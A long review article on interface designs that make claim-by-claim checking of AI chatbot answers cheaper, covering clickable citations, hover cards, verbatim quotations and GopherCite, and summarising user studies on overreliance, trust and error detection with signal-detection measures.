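# Interface designs that make claim-level checking of AI answers cheap

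## What it costs to check a claim, and how studies measure success

Claim-level checking means judging each statement in an AI answer separately against evidence, instead of accepting or rejecting the whole answer. It is needed because the large language models behind AI chatbots and search assistants sometimes produce false statements that read as fluently as true ones, and a single answer often contains both. Researchers in human-computer interaction have therefore built interfaces that make these answers easier to check. Some place quotations from the source inside the answer or link a phrase to the passage that supports it. Others show the source beside the answer or mark statements that a program rates as doubtful.

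In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy percent said that generative AI errs at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, three quarters said they check results at least some of the time. Those who don't check mentioned low stakes, trust in the tool, and time. One respondent used AI "to be quick and that's an extra step". These habits are self-reported, and in practice few readers open the sources an answer cites.

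### The steps of a check

Suppose someone asks an assistant how a local clinic did last year and gets this reply: "The clinic treated 4,100 patients in 2024, 12% more than in 2023. Its average wait fell to 19 days because it hired two nurses." The two sentences contain four claims: the number of patients, the 12% rise, the fall in the average wait to 19 days, and the cause of that fall.

To check the claim about the cause, the reader first has to notice that it could be wrong, which is not easy because it reads as smoothly as the figures around it. The reader then has to find the source, the clinic's annual report, and the relevant passage, on page 31 of 60. There the reader learns that the average wait fell from 26 to 19 days and, two sentences later, that two nurses arrived in November. Next, the reader must judge whether this supports the claim. It does not, because nothing in the report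 connects the nurses with the shorter wait. Finally, the reader acts on the verdict by striking out the "because" or asking the clinic.

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish skepticism (seeing that a response may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A person may be skeptical but never check, check but miss the error, or rely on an answer despite seeing that it needs checking.

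Interface designs shorten different steps of checking a claim. A flag, a visible mark on a doubtful claim, helps the reader notice it. An evidence link opens the source span, the exact stretch of text or table cell offered as evidence, so the reader can hover or click instead of searching for the document and the passage. A quotation puts the source's words in the answer, but the reader sees only the words the system chose to quote. A side-by-side view saves switching between windows and keeps the surrounding text visible, which also helps the reader judge whether the source supports the claim. With all of these designs, the reader still has to make that judgment, for example when the answer joins two statements with "because" and the source makes both statements without that link.

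Noticing a possible error is the step that people most easily skip without knowing it. About 11% of the people who answered the question on checking told Kelley and colleagues that they check when a result looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they know. The researchers warn that this habit fails when an answer contains only errors that the reader cannot spot. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists detecting relevant cues as a precondition for successful monitoring, and poor interface design as one thing that can impede it.

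When a tool gives no signal of doubt, a reviewer also has no reason to check one claim before another. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) calculated, for financial documents, how much AI output a person would have to inspect to keep remaining errors within 1% of the items. The share was 100% for a tool that stated no confidence and 49% for one that cited passages and stated its confidence, although the second tool stayed within the limit in only 17 of 20 configurations. The study involved no human reviewers, and its citation test checked only whether the cited passage exists in the document, not whether it supports the claim, which was the issue in the clinic example.

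Some steps in checking a claim take more effort than others, and every new reader has to repeat them, as *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out about scientific papers. A link that shortens the check by two minutes therefore saves that time for each person who checks.

A successful check shows only that the cited source supports the claim, and the source can be wrong. If the clinic left people who gave up waiting out of its average, the 19-day figure is supported but misleading. An unsupported claim can also be true; for example, the nurses may have shortened the wait even though that link isn't in the report. An evidence link shows where a reader can find support for a claim, which may not be where the model got it.

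### When a check is worth its cost

A reader gains by checking a claim when

(chance the claim is false) × (chance the check catches it) × (loss if the error gets through) > cost of the check.

Suppose an answer has 20 claims, each with a 5% chance of being false, so one is false on average. A check catches a false claim 80% of the time. An error would take 150 minutes to fix in any of the four important claims and 15 minutes in any of the other 16. Checking an important claim is then worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 150 = 6 minutes, and checking a minor one is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 15 = 0.6 minutes, or 36 seconds.

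Suppose an AI answer contains 20 claims, four of them important. If checking each claim takes three minutes of searching through a PDF, a sensible reader checks only the four important ones, which takes 12 minutes. Evidence links that cut each check to 20 seconds make all 20 claims worth checking, in less than seven minutes total.

Trust affects which claims are worth checking, because the value of a check depends on how likely the reader thinks the claim is to be false. For a reader who thinks that one claim in 200 is false, checking an important claim is worth 36 seconds and checking a minor one is worth less than four. This reader checks nothing by hand and, if given the link, opens it only for the four important claims. Flags also change how likely the reader thinks each claim is to be false. If a program flags four claims that each have a 20% chance of being false, and the other 16 have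 a 1.25% chance each, checking an unflagged minor claim is worth nine seconds, which is less than the click takes. The flags save time, but the errors they miss get less scrutiny than they would in an answer without flags.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who decides how many minutes to spend searching an AI draft that contains at most one consequential error. If there is an error, the chance of having found it after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one, so each minute is less likely than the last to turn it up. The worker should stop when the chance that the draft still contains an error falls to κ/(L − R), where L is the loss if an error gets through and R is the loss if the worker finds and repairs it. With κ at 5 minutes, L at 600 and R at 10, this threshold is about 0.85%.

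If the AI's error rate is below the threshold of 0.85%, checking isn't worth the effort. Above it, a worker with accurate beliefs about the error rate keeps checking until the chance of a remaining error falls to 0.85%, whether the AI started at 5% or 20%. A more accurate model within that range therefore makes the work faster but lets just as many errors through. Making checking easier does reduce errors, and halving κ lowers the threshold to about 0.42%. In the same model, a worker who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are can save about 12 minutes of work per task but lose 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted.

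Lijo tested the prediction about over-trust on AI reviewers that checked short briefs against company filings. When the prompt understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief than when it had the true rate, and it missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none. However, the prompts stated the costs explicitly and the reviewers were software, so experiments on people are needed to learn whether people weigh effort in this way.

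### Mazes, explanations and verifiability

The best-known experiments on that question concern overreliance, which means accepting AI output that is wrong. Appropriate reliance means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Many studies had found that people did not catch more AI mistakes when the AI explained itself, though designers had hoped they would. Some researchers attributed this to ingrained biases. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed instead that people choose whether to engage with a task, and that in many earlier studies reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task alone.

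They tested this with 731 online participants, using mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them correct, and a simulated AI suggested an exit that was right 80% of the time. In some conditions the AI also showed its path. When the suggestion was wrong, the path always went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

In the first study, a highlighted path made no detectable difference to overreliance in small mazes (10 × 10 squares) or medium ones (25 × 25), although the researchers had predicted an effect for the medium size. The highlighted path reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 × 50), which take real effort to solve alone. The second study also tested the same path as written directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze. People who got the written directions overrelied more than those who saw the highlight, and about as much as those who got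 no explanation.

A third, exploratory study made the mistakes even more obvious. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to 0%, but only 15 people saw that version. In the fourth study, people overrelied less when a correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last, participants gave up more pay to get an explanation when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to read.

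The results fit the cost-benefit account well. The highlighted and written paths make a particularly clean comparison because they contain the same information but take different amounts of effort to read. Mazes are a favourable case, though. Anyone can see that a path through a wall is wrong, whereas a passage in a report can be vague or fail to address the one word that matters. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations were ideal and that the stakes were low.

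Fok and Weld (2023) generalize this point in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's recommendation. They compare the maze to computing problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. They also give examples with text. If an assistant states that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights "born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can verify the claim from the highlight alone. But if a program rates a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that influenced the rating, the reader still has to go through the review, because it may turn hostile at the end.

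To support the thesis, Fok and Weld tabulated 29 decision tasks from published experiments and recorded whether the person and the AI together did better than either did alone. The team did better in all five tasks where the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, a recommendation with a confidence score and no explanation had worked too. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations "enable verification" after the results were published, and five positive cases are few.

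They also note that verification can be one-sided, since an illegal path through a maze does not prove that no legal path exists. Similarly, a source span that fails to support a claim gives the reader a reason to withhold belief, but another document may still support it.

Later studies mostly support the thesis. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, gave 274 people advice with different kinds of explanation, and none of the explanations improved reliance compared with advice alone. Explanations with examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw them also relied more on wrong advice. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources reduced reliance on incorrect ones. *To Believe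 or Not To Believe* (2026) also reports that AI-written explanations made people worse at detecting wrong answers.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether making a language model's reasoning easier to read is enough to help raters tell right answers from wrong. They rewrote the reasoning as numbered steps, in formal prose or in simpler words. All three rewrites made raters worse on school arithmetic, and the changes elsewhere were small and mixed. Adding new information did help on factual questions. When a stronger model checked each claim and the rewrite noted the ones it had flagged, raters improved in all six comparisons. Most of the raters were language models. The 19 human raters were students, who judged mathematics answers in their original wording and did slightly worse with the reasoning (81% right) than without it (84%).

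This need not contradict the maze results, because the highlighted path was proof that people could take in at a glance, while the simpler wording added no evidence. Reducing reading effort seems to help when people are reading evidence.

### Counting the errors that readers catch

To find out whether an interface helps, researchers often plant false claims, called seeded errors, and record which claims readers reject. The error detection rate, H, is the share of false claims that readers reject, and the false rejection rate, F, is the share of true claims that they reject. Overreliance on individual claims is 1 − H.

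Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well people catch errors. Zhu and colleagues observe that if a model is right 90% of the time, a person who accepts everything scores 90% without catching any errors. The table shows three invented readers who each judge 200 claims, 20 of which are false.

| Reader | False claims rejected (H) | True claims rejected (F) | Overall accuracy | d-prime | Criterion |
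|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 16 of 20 (80%) | 36 of 180 (20%) | 80% | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| Lenient | 10 of 20 (50%) | 9 of 180 (5%) | 90.5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Accepts everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 180 | 90% | undefined | undefined |

The strict reader catches the most errors and has the lowest accuracy.

Trust and confidence ratings are even weaker evidence, because a reader may give the same rating after checking all of an answer or none of it. Blanchard and colleagues conclude from their review that satisfaction and confidence are not sufficient stand-ins for appropriate reliance. They cite an experiment in which people enjoyed an AI search tool more than ordinary search even when their decisions were less accurate. Speed is ambiguous too, because readers also finish sooner when they stop checking.

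The last two columns of the table come from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell true from false from the general readiness to accept. Imagine that each claim leaves the reader with some amount of doubt, that false claims on average leave more, and that the reader rejects a claim whenever the doubt passes a personal threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

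d-prime = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

Here z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For a given share, it returns the point on the bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84, z(0.2) is −0.84 and z(0.05) is −1.64. For the strict reader, d-prime is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 and the criterion is 0. For the lenient reader, d-prime is 0 + 1.64 = 1.64 and the criterion is 0.82. The two are almost equally good at telling true claims from false ones, but the lenient reader needs more doubt before rejecting a claim. A reader who rejects true and false claims at the same rate has a d-prime of zero. The last row has gaps because z has no finite value at 0% or 100%.

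If an interface raises the lenient reader's H from 50% to 69% and F from 5% to 13%, d-prime stays at about 1.6 while the criterion falls to about 0.3. The reader has become more suspicious of all claims but no better at telling false claims from true ones. A study that measured only H would count this as a success. The change may still be worthwhile where a missed error has serious consequences.

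Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found the same kind of shift in the opposite direction. Their 290 participants judged whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, and some participants saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d-prime differed significantly between the groups, but participants who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present. Knowing more about the task did not prevent this.

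Comparing these figures across papers takes care because authors define a "hit" differently. In the formulas above, a hit is the rejection of a false claim, so a higher criterion means a greater readiness to accept. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts the acceptance of correct advice as a hit, so a higher criterion computed from its rates would mean less readiness to accept.

H and F also don't show how a reader reached a verdict. A reader may reject a false claim because they opened the source or because they already knew the answer. Casolin and colleagues argue that researchers need a person's unaided answer to separate the AI's effect from what would have happened anyway. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) notes that outcome measures cannot distinguish considered reliance from blind compliance.

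Fok and Weld object to grading reliance by outcomes at all. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, deferring to the AI is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. They would call reliance appropriate whenever the AI has the better expected performance. That is a fair way to judge a reader's strategy, but the number of false claims that get past the reader still matters when judging an interface. A study can explain that number better if it also records who opened the evidence and how long they spent on it.

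## Ordinary clickable citations: who opens them and what they do to trust

Most AI assistants that search the web put a number or icon after a sentence that links to a web page. Finer-grained designs, such as quotations inside the answer and links from single phrases, try to improve on this. In the clinic example, a citation after the sentence about the two nurses would open the annual report at its first page. The reader would then have to find the passage and decide which of the sentence's two claims the citation is meant to support.

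In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI Systems*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked nine AI systems 30 questions in July 2025 and collected the 1,517 references in the answers. All nine systems put clickable references in the text. Seven showed a preview on hover, six also listed references in a sidebar, and five listed them below the answer. In repeated runs, the number of references ranged from an average of 2.1 per answer for DeepSeek to exactly 10 every time for Claude. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports more recent measurements, with an average of one to eight references per answer, depending on the platform, and 1–2% of citations hallucinated.

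### Trust rises when citations are present

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether people trust an answer more when it has citations. In March 2024, 303 online participants each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own through a website, which returned answers of up to three sentences. Participants saw no citations, one, or five. The citations came from a Google search for the answer's text, so they were pages on the same subject but not necessarily the model's sources. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, the site instead showed random addresses from other participants' questions. Hovering over a citation showed its web address. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

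Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between none and one was statistically significant, but the difference between one and five was not.

Ding and colleagues conclude that trust rose even when the citations were random. The evidence for that is thinner than it sounds. After adjusting for age, education, politics and other characteristics, their regression gives

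trust = baseline + 0.394 × (has citations) − 0.268 × (citations are random).

Relevant citations therefore added 0.39 points and random ones added 0.13 (0.394 − 0.268), but the paper does not test whether 0.13 differs from zero. The regression also treats some 3,000 ratings from 303 people as independent. Because one person's ten ratings tend to resemble each other, the true margins of error are probably wider than the published ones.

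Even the penalty for random citations is hard to interpret. Participants could see that a citation was irrelevant only by hovering over it, and they did so for fewer than one cited answer in ten. Those few answers probably could not have lowered the average by 0.27 points, so chance differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

A much larger experiment provides stronger evidence for the same point. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Some people saw the answers with reference links and others without. Links increased trust and willingness to share the answer with a friend, with no detectable difference between valid links and broken or hallucinated ones. The effect was larger among people with less education and people outside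 the technology industry, but trust rose significantly on only three of the nine questions.

Hallucinated pages are now rare, but the result also matters for real pages that do not support the claims they are cited for. A reader who never opens the link cannot tell such a page from a good source.

Showing where an answer came from may do less for trust than a working link. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Trust in answers with source icons, which nobody could click, was not detectably higher than trust in answers with no icons or other indicators. By contrast, one person interviewed before the experiment had said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research".

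The same experiment shows that people can tell little about an answer's accuracy from the answer alone. Some participants saw a wrong version, such as one that gave the blood pressure drug's starting dose as 500 mg instead of 100 mg. On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, wrong answers averaged 3.63 and right ones 3.78.

### Why people who check report less trust

Ding and colleagues also found that trust was lower when participants had hovered over a citation. They had predicted this from a theory that treats trust as the opposite of monitoring. For example, someone who trusts a mechanic doesn't watch the repair.

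The experimenters randomly assigned who saw citations but let participants choose whether to check them. Those who already doubted the answers were probably more likely to check, so we can't conclude that checking made people trust the answers less.

Suppose people rate their trust in 100 answers. They doubt 20 of them, which they rate 6, and rate the other 80 at 8.5. They check 10 of the doubted answers and 4 of the others, and checking doesn't change any ratings. The 14 checked answers average 6.7 and the 86 unchecked ones average 8.2. The 1.5-point gap comes entirely from which answers people chose to check.

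Two other findings suggest that checking a citation had little effect on trust. After people checked a citation, their trust did not fall detectably on later questions, even when the citation was random. Trust was 7.55 for answers with random citations that people checked, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. But only 193 answers in the experiment had a checked citation, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

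The direction of the correlation also varies between studies. Li and Aral found that people with more trust in the AI answers clicked on results more often but spent less time on them. Some people may click because they doubt an answer and others because they want to read more about it. To find out how checking affects trust, researchers would have to choose at random which answers people check, or ask people to rate their trust before and after checking.

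### What sources did to right and wrong answers

None of these experiments counted how many false claims people rejected. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* measured something similar, and its results are more favourable to sources.

The researchers first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each while thinking aloud on a video call. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong 13 times, and participants accepted the wrong answer in nine of those cases, with an average confidence of 6.15 out of 7. The participants then retried the same questions with suggested follow-up prompts, such as a request for sources.

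Across both rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. One question asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and the participant accepted its answer until they checked a source and saw the mistake. But in four of the 30 cases where participants checked sources, they still ended up agreeing with a wrong answer. In the second round, confidence rose in 19 of 47 cases, but the final answer changed in only three.

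The controlled experiment that followed had 308 participants. Each answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half included an explanation (a paragraph of supporting detail), and half included three clickable sources, with each participant seeing all eight combinations once. The researchers asked participants not to search elsewhere, and chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly.

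The table restates the results as error detection and false rejection rates. The d-prime values follow from these group averages by the formula given earlier.

| Theta's response | Wrong answers rejected (H) | Right answers rejected (F) | d-prime | Confidence (1–7): wrong / right answers | Minutes spent: wrong / right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 | 4.92 / 4.55 | 0.89 / 1.05 |
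| With explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 | 5.47 / 5.26 | 1.05 / 1.08 |
| With sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 | 5.43 / 5.50 | 1.39 / 1.24 |
| With both | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 | 5.61 / 5.83 | 1.44 / 1.30 |

People who saw only the answer rejected right answers more often than wrong ones, so their d-prime is negative. The choice of questions explains this, since the wrong answer tended to look more plausible.

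Adding sources to a bare answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They rejected wrong answers more often, by 10 percentage points, and right answers less often, by about six. Explanations lowered both rejection rates. Adding an explanation to an answer that already had sources undid most of the sources' benefit on wrong answers, lowering the rejection rate from 31.8% to 23.1%.

Still, people accepted 68% of the wrong answers that came with sources alone. When Theta was wrong, sources also raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43. Part of that rise may be justified, because participants were rating their own final answer and some of them had caught the mistake. But explanations raised confidence by about as much, even though they made participants less likely to catch mistakes.

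Participants opened at least one source for 26% of the answers that had them (318 of 1,232). Most participants (189 of 308) never opened one, while 45 did every time. When Theta was wrong, participants rejected its answer 37% of the time if they opened a source, 24% if they had sources but didn't open them, and 20% if they had no sources. They spent about twice as long on questions where they opened a source (2.1 minutes versus 1.1).

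Even people who opened a source accepted the wrong answer in 63% of cases. This may be partly because the links led to whole pages. To check the claim about Brazil, a reader had to find the country's population on one page and the continent's on another, then divide.

As in the study by Ding and colleagues, people chose which sources to open, and those who opened sources rated Theta's justification lower. But here the gap was larger when Theta was wrong (0.79 points on a seven-point scale) than when it was right (0.25 points). Prior doubt alone should produce similar gaps, unless the wrong answers already looked worse to the people who clicked. Reading the sources therefore probably lowered some of the ratings.

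Some mistakes were visible without opening anything. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Participants missed or ignored most of these contradictions, accepting 70% of the wrong answers that contained them, compared with 83% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. The difference fits the cost-benefit account, because readers can see both halves of a contradiction in the explanation itself. However, the researchers had not planted the contradictions, which occurred in only three questions, so those questions may have been easier.

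The results of this experiment and the one by Ding and colleagues are compatible. Ding's participants rated their trust in answers to their own questions, and hovering showed them only a web address. Theta's users had to commit to an answer and could read real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate. Citations can make people trust answers more in general while helping the minority who read them catch some errors.

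The favourable result may not carry over to everyday use. Theta was wrong half the time, far more often than current assistants are on simple factual questions. The researchers also warn that irrelevant or broken sources could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

### How often people look at references

People say they check AI answers more often than they appear to. Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly, and 95% said they verified answers some of the time. The most common methods included reviewing the AI's sources and looking for more information online.

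Ouyang and Narechania recorded how often 12 undergraduates hovered over or clicked references while using all nine systems and judging the accuracy of the answers. The instructions didn't mention the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, and participants often agreed with an answer without looking at its references.

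Twelve students are too few to rank the systems. The paper also does not specify whether the rates are shares of answers or of individual references, which makes a large difference because a typical ChatGPT answer has nine or ten references. But these students had been asked to judge accuracy, so people who just want an answer would probably check references even less often. The paper does not report how many wrong answers the students accepted.

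In the Theta research, people clicked on sources 64% of the time when thinking aloud in front of a researcher, compared with 26% in the online experiment. Small observed studies may therefore overstate how often people check sources in private.

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, 42% of participants who saw citations hovered over at least one. Men, liberals and people in cities did so more often, while the type of question made no detectable difference. Of the 101 people shown five citations, 59 hovered at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 shown one. This may not mean they read more carefully, since the mouse is also more likely to cross a citation by accident when there are five.

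### Lists, hover cards, footers and sidebars

If few people open citations, a better layout might encourage them. He and Liu ran two experiments on this question. Each source had a card with its title, website and a short extract, and the layouts differed in where the card appeared:

- **Collapsible list:** the cards stay hidden until the reader clicks a "Used Sources" button above the answer.
- **Hover card:** a card appears when the reader hovers over its citation.
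- **Footer:** all the cards stand below the answer.
- **Aligned sidebar:** the cards stand beside the answer, level with the citations they belong to.

*Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) describes the December 2025 experiment, which randomly assigned 394 people to one of these layouts or to a version without visible sources. Participants exchanged at least four messages with a chatbot and then wrote a short essay on universal health care, social media regulation or gene editing in human embryos. *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) describes the January 2026 experiment, which had 372 participants and the same topics and layouts, but no version without sources. It required everyone to cite at least four sources and showed them a video on how to use the layout.

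Neither paper says whether the two experiments share participants, but the samples appear to be separate. The first experiment paid $3 and took a median of 18 minutes, while the second paid $4 and took 23. Participants' average ages were 43.6 and 44.9, and the sampling methods differed. But both experiments recruited through the survey site Prolific, so some people may have taken part in both.

| Layout | Hovers over cards per person, December | Hovers over cards per person, January | Sources opened per person, January | Seconds spent reading sources, January |
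|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | 3.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 69 |
| Hover card | 5.2 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 23 |
| Footer | 26.7 | 26.0 | 2.2 | 41 |
| Aligned sidebar | 24.0 | 33.1 | 2.6 | 52 |

People hovered far more over permanently visible cards, though some of this may be the mouse crossing a larger target. But in both experiments they opened the most sources with the collapsible list and the fewest with the hover card, although in December even the list averaged only 0.85 clicks per person. A preview seems to replace the visit to the page. This saves time when the extract contains the evidence, but the reader may miss a qualification elsewhere on the page.

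The layout also affected when people looked at sources. In January, sidebar users went from writing to looking at sources 52% of the time, compared with 32% for users of the collapsible list. Hover-card users tended to insert a citation and keep writing. Footer users cited fewer sources after the fourth message, perhaps because the earlier cards had scrolled out of view.

In the January experiment, layout had no significant effect on people's trust in the system, their satisfaction with it or how transparent they found it. People did find the sidebar less useful than the collapsible list when there were few citations, and the hover card's workload grew relative to the list's as the number of citations increased.

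These results need careful reading because the effect of each layout depends on the number of citations. For perceived usefulness, the estimated difference between the sidebar and the list is

−1.41 + 0.04 × (number of citations).

Unless He and Liu centred the citation count, which neither paper mentions, the −1.41 describes a session with no citations at all. The average January session had about 26, which gives −1.41 + 1.04 = −0.37, a much smaller disadvantage. (The units are log-odds of a higher rating.)

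The same applies to the most striking result of the December experiment, that people with the sidebar moved further towards agreeing with the statement they were writing about, such as that the US government should provide universal health care. Compared with showing no sources, the estimated effect is 1.89 − 0.06 × (number of citations), or 0.33 if the December sessions also had about 26 citations. The decline with more citations was not statistically significant, so the size of the effect at 26 citations is uncertain. The agreement result is also one of 72 layout coefficients in the December paper, and three or four of that many would pass the usual significance threshold by chance. The January paper reports no result on attitude change.

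A sidebar might make an answer more persuasive by keeping its supporting evidence in view. But a change of opinion on a contested policy question is not an error, and neither experiment measured whether people caught errors. The closest measure is the critical thinking scores that a language model gave the January essays. As the number of citations grew, sidebar users' scores rose relative to those of the collapsible-list group, especially for combining several sources. These scores reflect how well an essay uses evidence, and a well-argued essay can still repeat a false claim from the chatbot.

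## Verbatim quotations placed inside the answer

Unlike an ordinary citation, a quotation puts the source's exact words in the answer. With quotations, the reply about the clinic might read: "Its average wait fell to 19 days ('the average wait fell from 26 to 19 days') because it hired two nurses ('two nurses joined the clinic in November')." The reader can see, without leaving the answer, that the first quotation supports the shorter wait and that neither mentions a cause. People whom Warren and colleagues interviewed suggested this design themselves, expecting excerpts to make checking easier and hallucinations more obvious.

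### What string matching can confirm

A program can check a quotation by searching the source for the same sequence of characters (string matching). If the model invented the words, the search finds nothing. But both quotations in the clinic answer pass this check, even though the claim about the nurses has no support.

Matching also doesn't account for context. If the report contained the sentence "The board does not believe that the new nurses shortened the wait," an answer could quote "the new nurses shortened the wait" and pass, because those words are in the report. A match doesn't show that the source is right, either.

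Matching has to tolerate small differences, since a PDF may contain odd spacing or a different style of dash. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ignore such differences and accept an ellipsis if the fragments around it occur in the source in the same order. Under that rule, "The board does ... believe that the new nurses shortened the wait" would pass even if the omitted word were "not".

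Some systems accept even looser matches. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a program that compares a scientific paper with earlier work to judge whether its contributions are new. The program counts a phrase as matched when at least 60% of its words and punctuation marks agree with the source, so a changed number could get through. When the program judges that earlier work undercuts a contribution, it withdraws that judgment if every supporting quotation fails the check.

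### GopherCite

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, described GopherCite, an early system built around quotations. It was a version of Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model from the AI company DeepMind. GopherCite sent the user's question to Google Search, read the resulting pages and wrote a short answer, followed by a page title and one quotation from that page.

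Special characters marked where the answer, title and quotation began. Once the model started a quotation, the software let it continue only with text from the page, so it could not misquote. Even without this constraint, the model produced perfect quotations about 75% of the time after a little training.

The constraint guaranteed that quotations were verbatim, but the researchers used human ratings to teach the model which quotations to choose. Paid raters saw a question and two candidate answers, each with its quotation. They judged whether each answer was plausible (a reasonable reply to the question) and supported (the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true). They also chose the answer they preferred.

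Training started with about 5,000 answers that Gopher had written and raters had approved. The researchers then trained a reward model on 33,242 rated pairs to predict the raters' preferences. GopherCite used this model's scores to select the highest-scoring of up to 64 candidate answers to each question. In some versions, the scores also guided further training.

The reward model received the quotation but not the rest of the page, so it had the same evidence as a user. A quotation taken out of context could therefore score well if it looked convincing by itself.

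On 115 factual questions that people had typed into Google, raters found 80% of the best version's answers both plausible and supported. Answers and passages chosen by human annotators scored 83.5% on the same questions. The best version scored 67% on 121 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

GopherCite's scores improved when it declined to answer questions for which the reward model gave a low score. When it attempted 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its factual answers and more than 80% of its explanations were plausible and supported. For every 100 factual questions, it would give about 63 good answers and 7 poor ones instead of 80 and 20, withholding 17 good answers to avoid 13 poor ones. The trade-off is better for explanations, where it would withhold about 11 good answers to avoid 19 poor ones.

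GopherCite did much worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4% were true, so at least 36.9% were plausible, supported and false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. It also answered that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, and supported this with a quotation about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

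Raters' comments suggest they knew such answers were not literally true. The format contributed to the problem because a page about Red Bull is unlikely to include a statement that the drink does not make people grow wings, so a true answer had nothing to quote. Menick and colleagues point out that a short quotation also cannot support a claim such as "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which would require checking every president's occupation.

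### From pure quotation to free summary

Quotations make an answer easier to check but often less useful to read. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, measured this trade-off with five kinds of answer, ranging from extracts of the sources to free summaries. GPT-4 wrote a quoted answer from the extracts, then rewrote it in three freer styles. The researchers also tested GPT-4 answers for which Google's Vertex tool found citations afterwards, and answers from Google's Gemini chatbot as of August and September 2024.

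The questions included ordinary Google searches, requests for medical advice, requests to explain something to a third-grader, and questions that require combining facts from several sources. Thirty-one paid annotators rated the answers and judged whether the citations supported each sentence.

| Kind of answer | Use of the source's words | Average length (words) | Sentences not fully supported by their citations |
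|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | Extracts only | 236 | not counted |
| Quoted | Quotations joined by a few other words | 57 | 10% |
| Paraphrased | Same information, reworded | 60 | 11% |
| Entailed | May shorten and draw conclusions, but adds nothing | 33 | 15% |
| Abstractive | May add uncited claims | 38 | 24% |
| GPT-4 + Vertex | Citations found after writing | 34 | 57% |
| Gemini | Citations often found after writing | 48 | 83% |

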